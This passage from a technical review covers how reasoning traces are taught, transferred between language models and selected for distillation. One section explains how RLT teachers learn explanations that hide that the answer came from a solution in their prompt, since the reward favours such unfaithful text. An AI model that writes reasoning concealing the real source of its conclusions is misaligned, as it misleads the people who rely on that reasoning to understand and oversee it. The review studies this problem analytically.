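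If the student trained on the teacher's strings instead, it could soon learn to repeat whatever digit it wrote first, and would then always succeed. But RLT's KL penalty doesn't show that these strings are worth learning from. The untrained student gives every digit a probability of one half, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, at each position. An arbitrary string such as 0110100010, written with the same confidence, has the same divergence even though it follows no rule, because the penalty measures how far a text is from what the student does now.

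*Rebellious Student* (2026) offers some experimental support for valuing such departures. Its student and teacher share the same weights, but the teacher also has a successful solution in its context. The method reverses the signal that would pull the student towards the teacher's predictions. This is meant to encourage exploration, and it improved maths results for several model families. The experiments don't test RLT's penalty, because the student wrote the text, but they suggest that matching a teacher that has the solution isn't always a good target.

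### An explanation that conceals its source

An RLT teacher is given the solution in its prompt, so its explanations are not faithful accounts of how it reached that solution. Yet the prompt instructs it to show the exploration and backtracking that led there. The resulting text includes a proposed formula, doubts about whether it is right, and a test of it, as if the solution were still unknown.

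The KL penalty strengthens this tendency. If the teacher wrote "according to the solution above, the price is 12 pounds", it would report the true source of the answer. But a student with only the question would assign that sentence a very low probability, since its context contains no solution, so the reward would be lower. Training therefore favours explanations that don't mention the main cause of their conclusion, which the hint test counts as unfaithful.

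This means the student's gains can't count as evidence that its training traces were faithful, and Cetin and colleagues did not test whether the student's own traces are. The explanations can still be good training data; textbook authors also know the result before they write the derivation.

### Later versions

Researchers have mostly built variants of RLT instead of repeating the original experiment. One close successor is Pedagogical RL, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2026. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, describe its reward and test it. The teacher again has a reference solution, but the prompt tells it to solve the problem in its own way. At each token $t_j$ of its trace, the method measures a surprise gap:

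$$d_j = \log \frac{\text{student's probability of its favourite token}}{\text{student's probability of } t_j}.$$

If the student's favourite token has a probability of 0.06 and the teacher writes one with a probability of 0.05, the gap is only 0.18 nats, although the token itself was unlikely. Like RLT's penalty, this makes allowance for places where the student is unsure anyway. For a trace of $n$ tokens, the reward is

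$$R \cdot \exp\!\left[-\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \log\!\left(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta d_j}\right)\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward for a correct answer. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the penalty depends on the average gap, and when $\beta$ is large, it depends on the largest one, so this constant does the work of RLT's separate average and maximum. Multiplying by $R$ also means that a wrong answer earns nothing, however natural the trace.

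Wu and colleagues used this method with Qwen3-1.7B as both teacher and student. The training set covered 628 maths problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on the resulting traces with grafting, which trains an earlier version of the model on the same traces and adds a scaled-down copy of the weight changes to the finished model. Grafting improved on the original model both on new problems of the same kind and on older competition problems, while ordinary fine-tuning did worse on both. How much a student learns from a trace therefore also depends on the training procedure, which no score of the text can measure.

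*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) trains a model to rewrite another model's traces for a particular student. The reward also depends on how well the student predicts the text and the answer, but a trace gets zero if a check finds a failed step in it. A reliable check could catch the mistake in trace D. A trace also gets zero if it mentions that it revises earlier reasoning, so here too the reward favours text that doesn't reveal its origin.

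Cetin and colleagues suggested training teacher and student together, possibly as one model. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) develops this idea and defines a good teacher as one that causes an update in the same direction as the update that would most increase the student's own expected reward. This standard is closer to learnability than RLT's because it concerns what training does to the student. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), the teacher continues from the student's unfinished reasoning and earns a reward only if it reaches the right answer. Because the teacher has to work with the student's earlier steps, the reward doesn't need a separate term for how likely the student finds the text.

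A simpler approach leaves the teacher untrained. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, one model is both student and teacher. It writes a trace as the student, then predicts each token of that trace as the teacher, with the solution added to its context. Adhinarta argues that this skips the stage at which the teacher would stop depending on the solution, and that the student may then learn from leaked information about the solution.

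The results are mixed. Wu and colleagues found that the method hardly improved on the original reasoning models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, reports that giving the teacher extra information helped instruction-tuned models but harmed reasoning models, by up to 17% in relative terms. According to the review, the more the information presupposes the solution, the riskier it is. Cetin and colleagues used instruction-tuned models as students, so their results may not carry over to students that already reason at length.

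*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* tested whether a model chooses better continuations when it has the solution. It compared continuations chosen by the student with those chosen by the same model with the solution in its context, starting from about 150 points where the reasoning had gone wrong. With the solution, the success rate rose from 57.4% to 63.1% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters. It barely changed for the 4-billion model (73.7% to 74.3%) and fell slightly for the 8-billion model (80.5% to 79.3%).

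## Giving one model's trace to another

A trace placed in another model's prompt can also help that model without any training. Most experiments on this measure the second model's accuracy rather than the likelihood gain.

A reader can reach the right answer by copying it from the trace, by continuing the reasoning, or by solving the problem without the trace's help. In the pen example, a reader that receives trace B can copy the 12. A reader that receives only "18 pens make 6 packs of 3" can't copy the answer but can work it out. A strong reader answers 12 whatever the trace contains. Final accuracy is the same in all three cases.

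### Copying the answer and continuing the reasoning

Cheng and colleagues told these cases apart by revealing traces a little at a time. Three stronger models wrote the traces and four weaker ones read them, which gave 12 pairs. The models worked on AIME competition problems from 2024 to 2026, MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options) and ZebraLogic. In a ZebraLogic puzzle, the solver matches features such as names and phone models to houses in a row, and the solution counts only if every entry is right. The table shows how often each model succeeded alone, with its own full reasoning.

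| Model | Role | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Writer | 84% | 81% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | Writer | 70% | 76% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Writer | 77% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reader | 46% | 63% | 62% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Reader | 40% | 63% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reader | 37% | 62% | 25% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reader | 16% | 41% | 8% |

The researchers cut each trace into ten parts of similar length and gave the readers the first part, then the first two, and so on. In one mode, a program closed the reasoning section after the partial trace, so the reader had to answer immediately. In the other, the section stayed open, and the reader could continue reasoning before answering. Each reader answered five times per partial trace, and the researchers used the majority answer.

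Models given another model's complete trace scored nearly as well as the model that wrote it. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, where some of the models reading the trace also got the required answer format wrong. Based on these results alone, traces seem to work similarly on all three tasks.

The partial traces show large differences. For each case where the writer was right and the reader was right at least once, Cheng and colleagues found the shortest partial trace that led the reader to the correct answer, then checked whether that trace already stated the complete answer.

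| Problems | First successes before the answer appeared, answering at once | First successes before the answer appeared, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | – |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

On AIME, 94.5% of first successes in the answer-at-once mode came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. The four readers also improved almost in step as they saw more of a trace, although their own abilities differed widely. Copying explains both results, because a model that has to answer immediately can't carry out the remaining steps of a hard problem and needs the answer in the text.

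When the readers could continue reasoning before answering, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. In one example, the writer stated the answer 70% of the way through its trace. Readers that had to answer immediately were wrong until that point, but several that could continue reasoning were right earlier.

The search for the answer on AIME counted any place where the correct number stood alone. That number can appear in the working by coincidence, before the answer is reached. Such errors would raise the 94.5% and lower the 88.1%, so the figures may understate how often readers continued the reasoning.

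However, the 88.1% probably includes problems that the readers could have solved alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at 494 cases in which the reader failed without a trace but succeeded by continuing from a partial trace that didn't contain the answer. The three writers produced about 208 correct solutions, so the four readers could have had at most 832 successes. By this rough estimate, in about 60% of the successes the reader needed the trace and continued its reasoning.

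A judge model classified the partial traces in these 494 cases by their main content. It labeled 235 as an approach to the problem, 234 as concrete progress, and 25 as unclear. One problem involves a game in which players remove one or four tokens from a pile. The partial trace defined losing positions and explained how to find them all by starting from small piles, which is an approach. In another problem, three numbers add up to 300 and have to meet a further condition. The partial trace had already reduced that condition to a simpler equation, which is concrete progress. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so the even split is approximate.

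### Why exam questions and logic puzzles differ

MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge. The four readers already differed in accuracy before they saw any of the trace, and their ranking stayed roughly the same for much of it. So although 64.4% of first successes came before the answer appeared, many of them were probably on questions the reader could answer without the trace.

A reader can also succeed by luck when there are only a few options. If it picked one of ten options at random after each of ten partial traces, it would be right at least once on about 65% of questions. Real models repeat their guesses much more often than a random guesser would, but a correct guess counts as a first success even if the reader changes its answer at the next step. Cheng and colleagues give no MMLU-Pro figure with reasoning on, because they found it too hard to separate the trace's contribution from the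 reader's knowledge.

In ZebraLogic, the answer appears one entry at a time. Readers that had to answer immediately first succeeded after an average of 82.8% of the correct entries had appeared, compared with 37.7% for readers that could continue reasoning. Although 40.1% of first successes in the immediate-answer mode came before the complete answer, the readers had usually seen most of it and could often have filled the remaining gaps by elimination. When answers appear this way, copying the answer is hard to distinguish from continuing the reasoning.

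Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agreement among readers could show when a partial trace is long enough. On AIME, when they stopped the first time all four readers gave the same answer, accuracy was 11.9 points below the writer's. When they waited for the same unanimous answer at two steps in a row, accuracy was 1.5 points above the writer's, and the readers used 82% of the trace. But about 92% of these two-step agreements came after the trace had stated the answer, when the readers could copy it.

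### Problems beyond the reader's reach

Partial traces helped much less in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025). Li and Goyal gave ten models the first part of a stronger model's trace, from 20% to 80% of its length, and let them continue the reasoning. Each model was tested on maths problems it had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the problems that met this condition for all ten models, none succeeded more than 9.2% of the time.

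Success was higher on each model's own set of hard problems, averaging 26.7%, but 18.6% of the beginnings already contained the correct answer, so copying could account for much of this. Readers sometimes rejected a correct answer they had been given and then gave a wrong one.

Much of the contrast probably comes from how each study chose its problems. Cheng and colleagues included any problem that a reader got wrong without a trace, while Li and Goyal kept only those that the reader almost never solved. Cheng and colleagues also counted a success at any of the ten lengths, whereas Li and Goyal averaged over lengths. Both results make sense if a partial trace mainly helps with problems that are only slightly too hard for the reader.

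Li and Goyal also tested whether models can recover from a misleading trace. They interrupted a model's correct reasoning with the beginning of its reasoning about a different problem, then let it continue. On maths problems that all 15 models in this test normally solved every time, the models recovered and reached the right answer in 74.9% of runs on average. A model that solves problems well can still be bad at recovering. AM-Thinking-32B had the best scores on ordinary maths tests but recovered in only 33.4% of runs, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4%.

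The interruption was most harmful at the start, before the model had restated the problem. Most models recovered far more often when the researchers left the opening paragraph of the original reasoning in place. The restatement adds no information to the prompt, but it seems to keep the later reasoning on the right question.

### Agreement when the answer is missing

Another way to deal with copying is to remove the answer from the trace. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) did this with five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which ask for a clinical value from a patient's notes, and 100 examples from Instruction Induction, which ask for the rule that connects pairs of inputs and outputs. OpenAI's o4-mini deleted the sentences that stated the answer and kept the rest word for word. The models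 reading the trace then had to answer without reasoning further.

The main measure was agreement, meaning how often two models give the same answer. On MedCalc-Bench, sharing traces raised agreement from 25% to as much as 66%. A single model agreed with itself on only about 20% to 50% of these questions when it wrote its own trace more than once. On Instruction Induction, agreement rose from 54% to 62%. It started high partly because the scoring gives credit for similar wording.

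Models can agree on a wrong answer. The five models averaged no more than 41% accuracy on MedCalc-Bench in any tested condition, so pairs of them could have agreed on the correct answer in at most 41% of comparisons. If they agreed 66% of the time, they must have given the same wrong answer in at least a quarter of all comparisons. Some answers marked wrong may have been right, because the dataset's creators later corrected its answer key, but the pattern of agreement hardly changed when Pal and colleagues used the corrected version.

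The readers' accuracy depended strongly on which model wrote the trace. The table gives results on MedCalc-Bench for traces by GPT-OSS-20B and by Nemotron-1.5B, the weakest of the five.

| Reader | No trace | GPT-OSS trace, answer included | GPT-OSS trace, answer removed | Nemotron trace, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | 10% | 39% | 26% | 14% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18% | 40% | 44% | 15% |
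| GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 43% | 43% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 42% | 40% | 30% |
| DAPO-32B | 38% | 39% | 44% | 34% |

With only 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little. But when the stated answer was removed from the GPT-OSS trace, Nemotron lost 13 of the 29 points it had gained, so it seems to have relied heavily on copying. OpenThinker gained at least as much without the stated answer. Nemotron's traces hurt better models, and GPT-OSS fell from 45% without a trace to 24% with one from Nemotron.

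These readers had to answer immediately, but unlike the readers on AIME, most did well even when the trace didn't state the answer. The tasks and the editing probably explain the difference. A medical calculation often ends with putting numbers into a formula, and o4-mini deleted the conclusion but could leave that calculation in place. In the pen example, the same editing might remove "the pens cost 12 pounds" and leave "6 times 2", so the reader would need very little further reasoning to answer.

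Pal and colleagues also built traces by combining text from several models. At each step, some models proposed short continuations, and another model chose the one it found most likely. This resembles the KL penalty used to train teachers, since both favour text that a second model might have written itself. On MedCalc-Bench, agreement was highest with combined traces for which GPT-OSS chose the continuations. Readers averaged 38% to 40% accuracy with the combined traces, about the same as with traces from the better single models.

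### Training and human ratings

Reinforcement learning affected agreement and accuracy differently. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench with a right-or-wrong reward and gave the five readers the models' traces from before and after training.

| Writer | Writer's own accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Readers' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% → 45% | 25% → 44% | 25% → 46% |
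| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% → 18% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 39% |

After training, both models' traces led readers to the same answer more often, but only Llama's also led them to the right answer more often. A developer who measured only agreement would therefore have overestimated how much the other model's traces had improved.

Pal and colleagues tested whether people prefer the traces on which models agree. They asked 15 researchers in computer science and healthcare to rank traces for MedCalc-Bench problems and to rate how clear the steps were, how easy they were to follow and how confident the researchers felt in their understanding. Traces that produced more agreement among models received better ratings, and agreement predicted the ratings better than accuracy did.

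The correlation rests on only four points, one for each kind of trace the study compared. Participants rated the traces but didn't use them to answer questions, because many lacked the medical knowledge for the task. In at least one case, the ratings also diverged from how useful the traces were to other models. Traces from GPT-OSS and DAPO gave the five models that read them almost the same average accuracy (39% and 38%), but participants rated the clarity of GPT-OSS's traces 1.16 points lower on a five-point scale.

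### Model family and size

*CoT-X* (2025) is the largest comparison of writer-reader pairs. It uses eight models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each as both writer and reader. The resulting 64 pairs answered 7,501 multiple-choice questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. The traces often ran to thousands of tokens, so Qwen3-32B shortened them to between 64 and 1,024 tokens. For comparison, the researchers also cut the original traces off at the same lengths.

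Larger models wrote more useful traces and made better use of the traces they read. Pairing a 32-billion-parameter writer with a reader of 7 to 14 billion parameters kept much of the accuracy of two large models, with less compute. Pairs from the same family did best. Across families, Qwen3 readers did better with DeepSeek traces than DeepSeek readers did with Qwen3 traces.

The paper attributes these patterns to how compatible the models' reasoning formats are, but differences in knowledge could produce some of them. On its own, Qwen3-8B scored more than 40 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1-7B on these questions, so a Qwen3 reader would tend to score higher whatever trace it received. A fairer comparison would subtract each reader's accuracy with no trace from its accuracy with one. The same-family group also includes models reading their own traces, which hardly counts as transfer.

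Summaries had the largest advantage over cut-off traces when space was short. At 64 tokens, average accuracy was 52% with the summaries and 37% with the cut-off traces. *CoT-X* attributes this to preserving the important evidence. However, the shortest summaries also keep the conclusion, which the first 64 tokens of a long trace rarely reach, so much of the advantage may come from the receiving model copying that conclusion. The summarizer could also add its own knowledge, since it writes linking statements and Qwen3-32B scored 80% on the same questions unaided.

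Models that solve problems more accurately don't always write more usable traces. Roytburg and colleagues had two small reader models continue from partial traces, and found a correlation of −0.39 between a writer's accuracy and the usability of its traces. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 writers, at 81%, but its traces ranked eleventh for usability. Longer traces tended to be more usable, but the correlation with accuracy was almost the same after the researchers controlled for length. This suggests that the correlation isn't mainly due to accurate writers being concise and skipping steps that a weak reader needs.

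Across all 12 writers, the pattern is weaker than that example suggests, with a correlation of only about −0.17 between the accuracy and usability rankings. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate writers and ranked first and third for usability. The usability rankings were fairly consistent between the two readers, with a correlation of 0.90.

Usability also predicted how well weak models could check a writer's traces. Roytburg and colleagues inserted mistakes into maths traces and asked a small model which traces were wrong. The more usable a writer's traces were, the more often the small model's flags were correct, with a correlation of 0.90. On science questions, the relationship disappeared after they controlled for length, probably because the small model lacked the facts it needed to check the reasoning.

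With recent commercial models, too, a trace's usefulness depends on which model reads it. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong models could use GPT-6 Astra's compact reasoning almost fully, while weaker models benefited less and sometimes missed an answer stated in the reasoning.

### Why transfer doesn't establish faithfulness

If a model fails a problem without another model's trace but solves it with a part of the trace that doesn't contain the answer, that part probably contains reasoning the model can use. This shows more than a high likelihood gain from a complete trace does, because it rules out that the trace merely restates its conclusion.

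Successful transfer doesn't show that the writer used the reasoning in its trace. A reader would respond to trace A of the pen example in the same way whether its writer had worked out the 12 or remembered it, so an experiment with only the question, the text and a reader can't distinguish these cases. High agreement doesn't help, because a made-up argument can also convince other models. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating successful transfer as evidence that a trace explains its writer's behaviour.

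A faithful trace can also be useless to another model. If a model guesses and writes that it is guessing, its trace accurately describes where the answer came from but contains no reasoning for the other model to continue.

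## What students learn when trained on traces

To test whether a student can learn from a teacher's traces, researchers train it on traces for one set of problems, then give it new problems without the teacher's traces so that it has nothing to copy.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) used this test to compare ways of explaining a classifier. The teacher classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation marked 10% of the words in a review as important. The student learned to predict the teacher's labels from marked reviews, then was tested on new reviews without marks. The researchers either trained the student to attend more to the marked words or gave it the extra task of predicting which words were marked.

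One set of explanations was designed to convey only the verdict. It marked the first tenth of the words if the verdict was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. Readers could infer the verdict from the marks, so these explanations would get a perfect score on many tests that show readers the explanation. They add nothing during training, because the student already receives the verdict.

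| Marked words | Attention training, 1,000 reviews | Extra task, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 94.5% |
| Code for the verdict | 82.8% | 93.8% |
| Words the teacher attended to most | 93.9% | 96.6% |

The table shows how often one student, a BERT model, predicted the teacher's verdict. The code made the student less accurate, presumably because it drew attention to the opening of a review regardless of what it contained. With a smaller student and 4,000 reviews, the code raised accuracy from 71.1% to 77.4%. But random marks raised it to 75.8%, so most of that gain didn't depend on the verdict.

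Explanations by people also helped. With 600 reviews, human annotators' marks raised a student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, and the benefit shrank as the researchers randomly removed more marks.

In the pen example, trace B would fail this test because the student could learn that 18 pens cost 12 pounds from the answer alone. Trace A contains a method that also works for 30 pens. Unlike with the film reviews, a student trained on traces writes its own trace before it answers a new problem, so it can learn habits, such as checking a result, as well as facts and methods.

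### The best solver is often not the best teacher

Testing every possible set of traces this way takes a lot of compute because each set needs its own training run, so developers would like to choose traces in advance. One obvious rule, taking them from the most capable model, often fails.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. One comparison was between long traces from a reasoning model and short ones from an ordinary model of the same size. The other was between solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters and solutions from one with 3 billion. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average accuracy on five maths tests.

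| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short traces, and larger ones learned more from long traces. The Llama students showed the same pattern. The evidence on teacher size is weaker. According to the paper's summary, all students with up to 3 billion parameters learn more from a small teacher, but at 3 billion the large teacher was slightly better in both model families.

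What a student already knows matters as well as its size. A 1.5-billion-parameter student specialised in maths had a much smaller disadvantage with long traces than the general model of that size. Mixing long and short traces worked better than using either alone. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 45.9% with one long trace for every four short ones.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested 55 teacher-student pairs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.1% of the test problems and Qwen3-8B solved 82.5%. Yet a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 29.6% after training on R1's traces and 34.2% after training on Qwen3-8B's. Across the eleven teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its students' accuracy averaged only 0.23.

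### Choosing the traces a student finds likely

If traces have to suit the student, the student's own probabilities might show which ones do. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) introduced GRAPE, a method that collects answers to each question from several models and trains the student on the one to which the student already assigns the highest probability. They argue that training on unfamiliar text distorts what a model learned from its much larger original corpus.

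On coding and maths tests, Mistral-7B averaged 36.3% after training on the answers GRAPE selected. It averaged 32.7% both after training on answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model in the pool, and after training on three times as many randomly chosen answers. Among the students tested, training on GRAPE's selections beat training on the strongest model's answers by up to 13.8 percentage points.

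Those answers were fairly short. In *The Signal is in the Steps*, Just, Ko and Jia (2025) tried the method on reasoning traces of more than 12,000 tokens, all with correct final answers. It still worked when all the traces came from one teacher. They divided QwQ-32B's traces into thirds by their average log-probability under the student. Training on the least likely third gave an average accuracy of 32.0%, the middle third 34.9% and the most likely third 38.2%. The untrained student scored 35.3%, so training on the least likely third lowered its accuracy.

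Selecting traces by likelihood no longer worked with several teachers. The student assigned the highest likelihood to Qwen3-32B's traces but learned least from them. When the researchers pooled the traces of three teachers and chose one per problem, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 63.2% with the most likely traces and 65.1% with randomly chosen ones.

Repetition explains part of this failure. In one trace, the teacher calculated the answer 177 and then repeated it twice. The student gave the last digit a probability of 16% the first time, 90.4% the second time and 99.99% the third. The later mentions raise the average probability without adding information. Repetition raises the probability of errors too. In the sentence "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3", the probability of "3" rose from 4.9% at the first mention to 97.7% at the second. Stock phrases such as "Okay, so" also raise the average,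 because they are common and easy to predict.

Just and colleagues therefore score each step with only the question and the $k$ preceding steps in context. If a trace has steps $s_1, \dots, s_m$, and step $s_i$ has $n_i$ tokens, its local score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \log p_S(s_{i,j} \mid q,\, s_{i-k}, \dots, s_{i-1},\, s_{i,<j}).$$

This score leaves earlier statements of a result out of the context and gives a long step no more weight than a short one. Choosing traces by it raised the 32-billion-parameter student to 72.6%. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 44.0%, compared with 41.2% when the score used the full context.

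They attribute the improvement to students learning reusable steps rather than whole solutions. As evidence, they show that steps in test solutions closely resemble steps in the training data (average similarity 0.935), while whole solutions resemble each other less (0.760). This is weak support, because short, generic text would probably match more closely than long text anyway.

The local score also did less well in a larger comparison. Yang, Lai and colleagues tested their version of it with eleven teachers, and its average rank correlation with what students learned was 0.51, compared with 0.49 for ordinary average log-probability.

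### Familiar but not certain

A student can learn little from a trace whose tokens it already predicts with near certainty. Training on a token raises that token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the student already gives it. This factor is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.95 when $p$ is 0.05.

But the student may be unable to interpret a very unlikely token. Of six teachers tested with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, GPT-OSS-20B's traces had by far the highest average surprisal (1.36 nats per token) and gave the worst result, 42.7%. Magistral-Small's traces had the lowest surprisal (0.55) and gave 47.6%. Qwen3-8B's traces had a surprisal of 0.65 and gave the best result, 52.0%.

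Yang, Lai and colleagues look for tokens with a low probability that nevertheless rank high among the student's options. Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_j \min(\text{rank}_j,\, 100)}{\sum_j -\log p_S(t_j \mid q, t_{<j})}.$$

The student's favourite token has rank 1, and lower ratios are better. If every token in a trace were the student's favourite, with a probability of 0.9, the ratio would be 1/0.105, or 9.5. If every token were its second choice, with a probability of 0.1, the ratio would be 2/2.30, or 0.87. If every token had a rank of 100 and a probability of 0.0001, the ratio would be 100/9.21, or 10.9. The measure therefore penalises both traces the student could have written itself and traces very unlike its own. Trace C in the pen example could score well if the student ranked the opening guess second or third, even though that guess lowers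 the trace's likelihood.

The rank correlation between this ratio and the students' accuracy after training averaged 0.86 across the eleven teachers. The researchers then used each method to choose one of 33 traces for each of 5,000 problems.

| Student | Random trace | Most likely trace | Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | Best single teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2% | 73.4% | 78.6% | 77.4% |
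| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 23.5% | 28.5% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 46.4% | 53.2% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9% | 28.9% | 34.8% | 34.2% |

Choosing a teacher by the ratio did about as well as trying every teacher and keeping the best. This is better evidence than the correlation, which rests on only eleven sets of traces per student and depends on capping the rank at 100. With a cap of 50 or no cap, the correlation fell to 0.70. The tests covered mainly maths, and the researchers have no theory of why the ratio should work.

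Other work disagrees about how familiar the training text should be. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) picks the teacher whose opening tokens are most likely under the student model, which avoids generating complete traces from every candidate. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that difficult problems with long, varied reasoning were the most effective for distillation. The disagreement may be partly because one method selects teachers and the other selects problems, since a hard problem can still have a solution whose wording is familiar to the student.

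When a teacher's probabilities are available, developers can also choose which tokens to train on. *Explain in Your Own Words* (Kim and Baek, 2026) concentrates training on tokens where the student is unsure and the teacher is confident. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) uses a judge model to score the next token that the student and the teacher would each write. The judge rated the student's token at least as good as the teacher's at 28.8% of the points compared. Saadi and Wang train the student harder at these points because they argue it is ready to learn there. Their 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 60.0% on maths tests, about two points above the best competing method.

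Even a good teacher model transfers only part of its ability to its students. In *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise an 8-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy on competition problems by about 26 percentage points. Students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters gained 7.9 and 13.4 points, respectively, after training on the teacher's predictions for text the students had generated.

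The direction of the KL divergence is one reason a student can miss a new idea. A common version puts the student's distribution first, which multiplies the gradient for each token by the student's own probability for it. If the teacher favours a token that the student almost never writes, the student's probability for it hardly changes. With the teacher's distribution first, the gradient is the difference between the two probabilities, so the student's probability for that token rises quickly. Chen, Shao and colleagues put the teacher first for problems the student never solves and the student first for problems it sometimes solves. Their full method, which also trains on only some of the tokens, had the best average accuracy of the methods they compared.

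### Learning from wrong and meaningless traces

Students can improve after training on wrong traces, although all these methods assume that the content of a trace matters. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged 4,618 correct traces in various ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The table gives average accuracy on four maths tests.

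| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| Half of the digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced by inserted ones | 44.5% |

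The results support a more limited claim than the researchers' conclusion that students learn the structure of long reasoning and that the content of single steps has little effect. The student solved almost nothing when every digit was random, so content matters a great deal once none of it is reliable. Shuffling also damages content, because a step may then use a result that the trace hasn't reached yet. The student could already solve more than half of the problems, so it probably didn't need to learn arithmetic from these traces, only to reason at greater length and check its work.

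*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that students often learned more from model-written traces that all ended in wrong answers than from correct solutions written by humans. It offers two explanations: the model-written text was closer to what the students would write, and many of the wrong-answer traces contained correct steps.

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. The traces recorded each step of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check them exactly. In the "swapped" version, they paired each maze with its own correct path but a different maze's trace, which removed the connection between trace and problem. The table shows how often the models found a valid path before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded valid paths.

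| Training traces | Mazes without loops | After reinforcement learning | Mazes with randomly placed walls | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only paths | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Correct | 79.9% | 89.6% | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 98.5% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet did better than the models trained on correct traces. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, reinforcement learning improved the paths, but the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

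One possible reason is that a model trained on correct traces learns to depend on them, so a single mistake in thousands of tokens can make the path wrong. A model trained on swapped traces may learn to ignore the trace and work from the maze instead. The arithmetic models of Wang, Alazali and Zhong also began relying on the question when their training traces became unreliable. This would also explain why accuracy first fell and then recovered as Valmeekam and colleagues swapped more of the traces. It doesn't explain why irrelevant traces were so much better than none. The extra tokens may give the model more room for computation before it writes the path.

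Later work from the same group and outside collaborators found that a model trained on swapped traces did poorly on long problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap on artificial school maths problems. The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of ordinary test problems correctly, but most of those problems were short. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. Always answering zero would score about 15%. A model trained on correct traces solved 98.8% of the problems with fifteen operations and 58.0% of those with 23, which were longer than any it had trained on.

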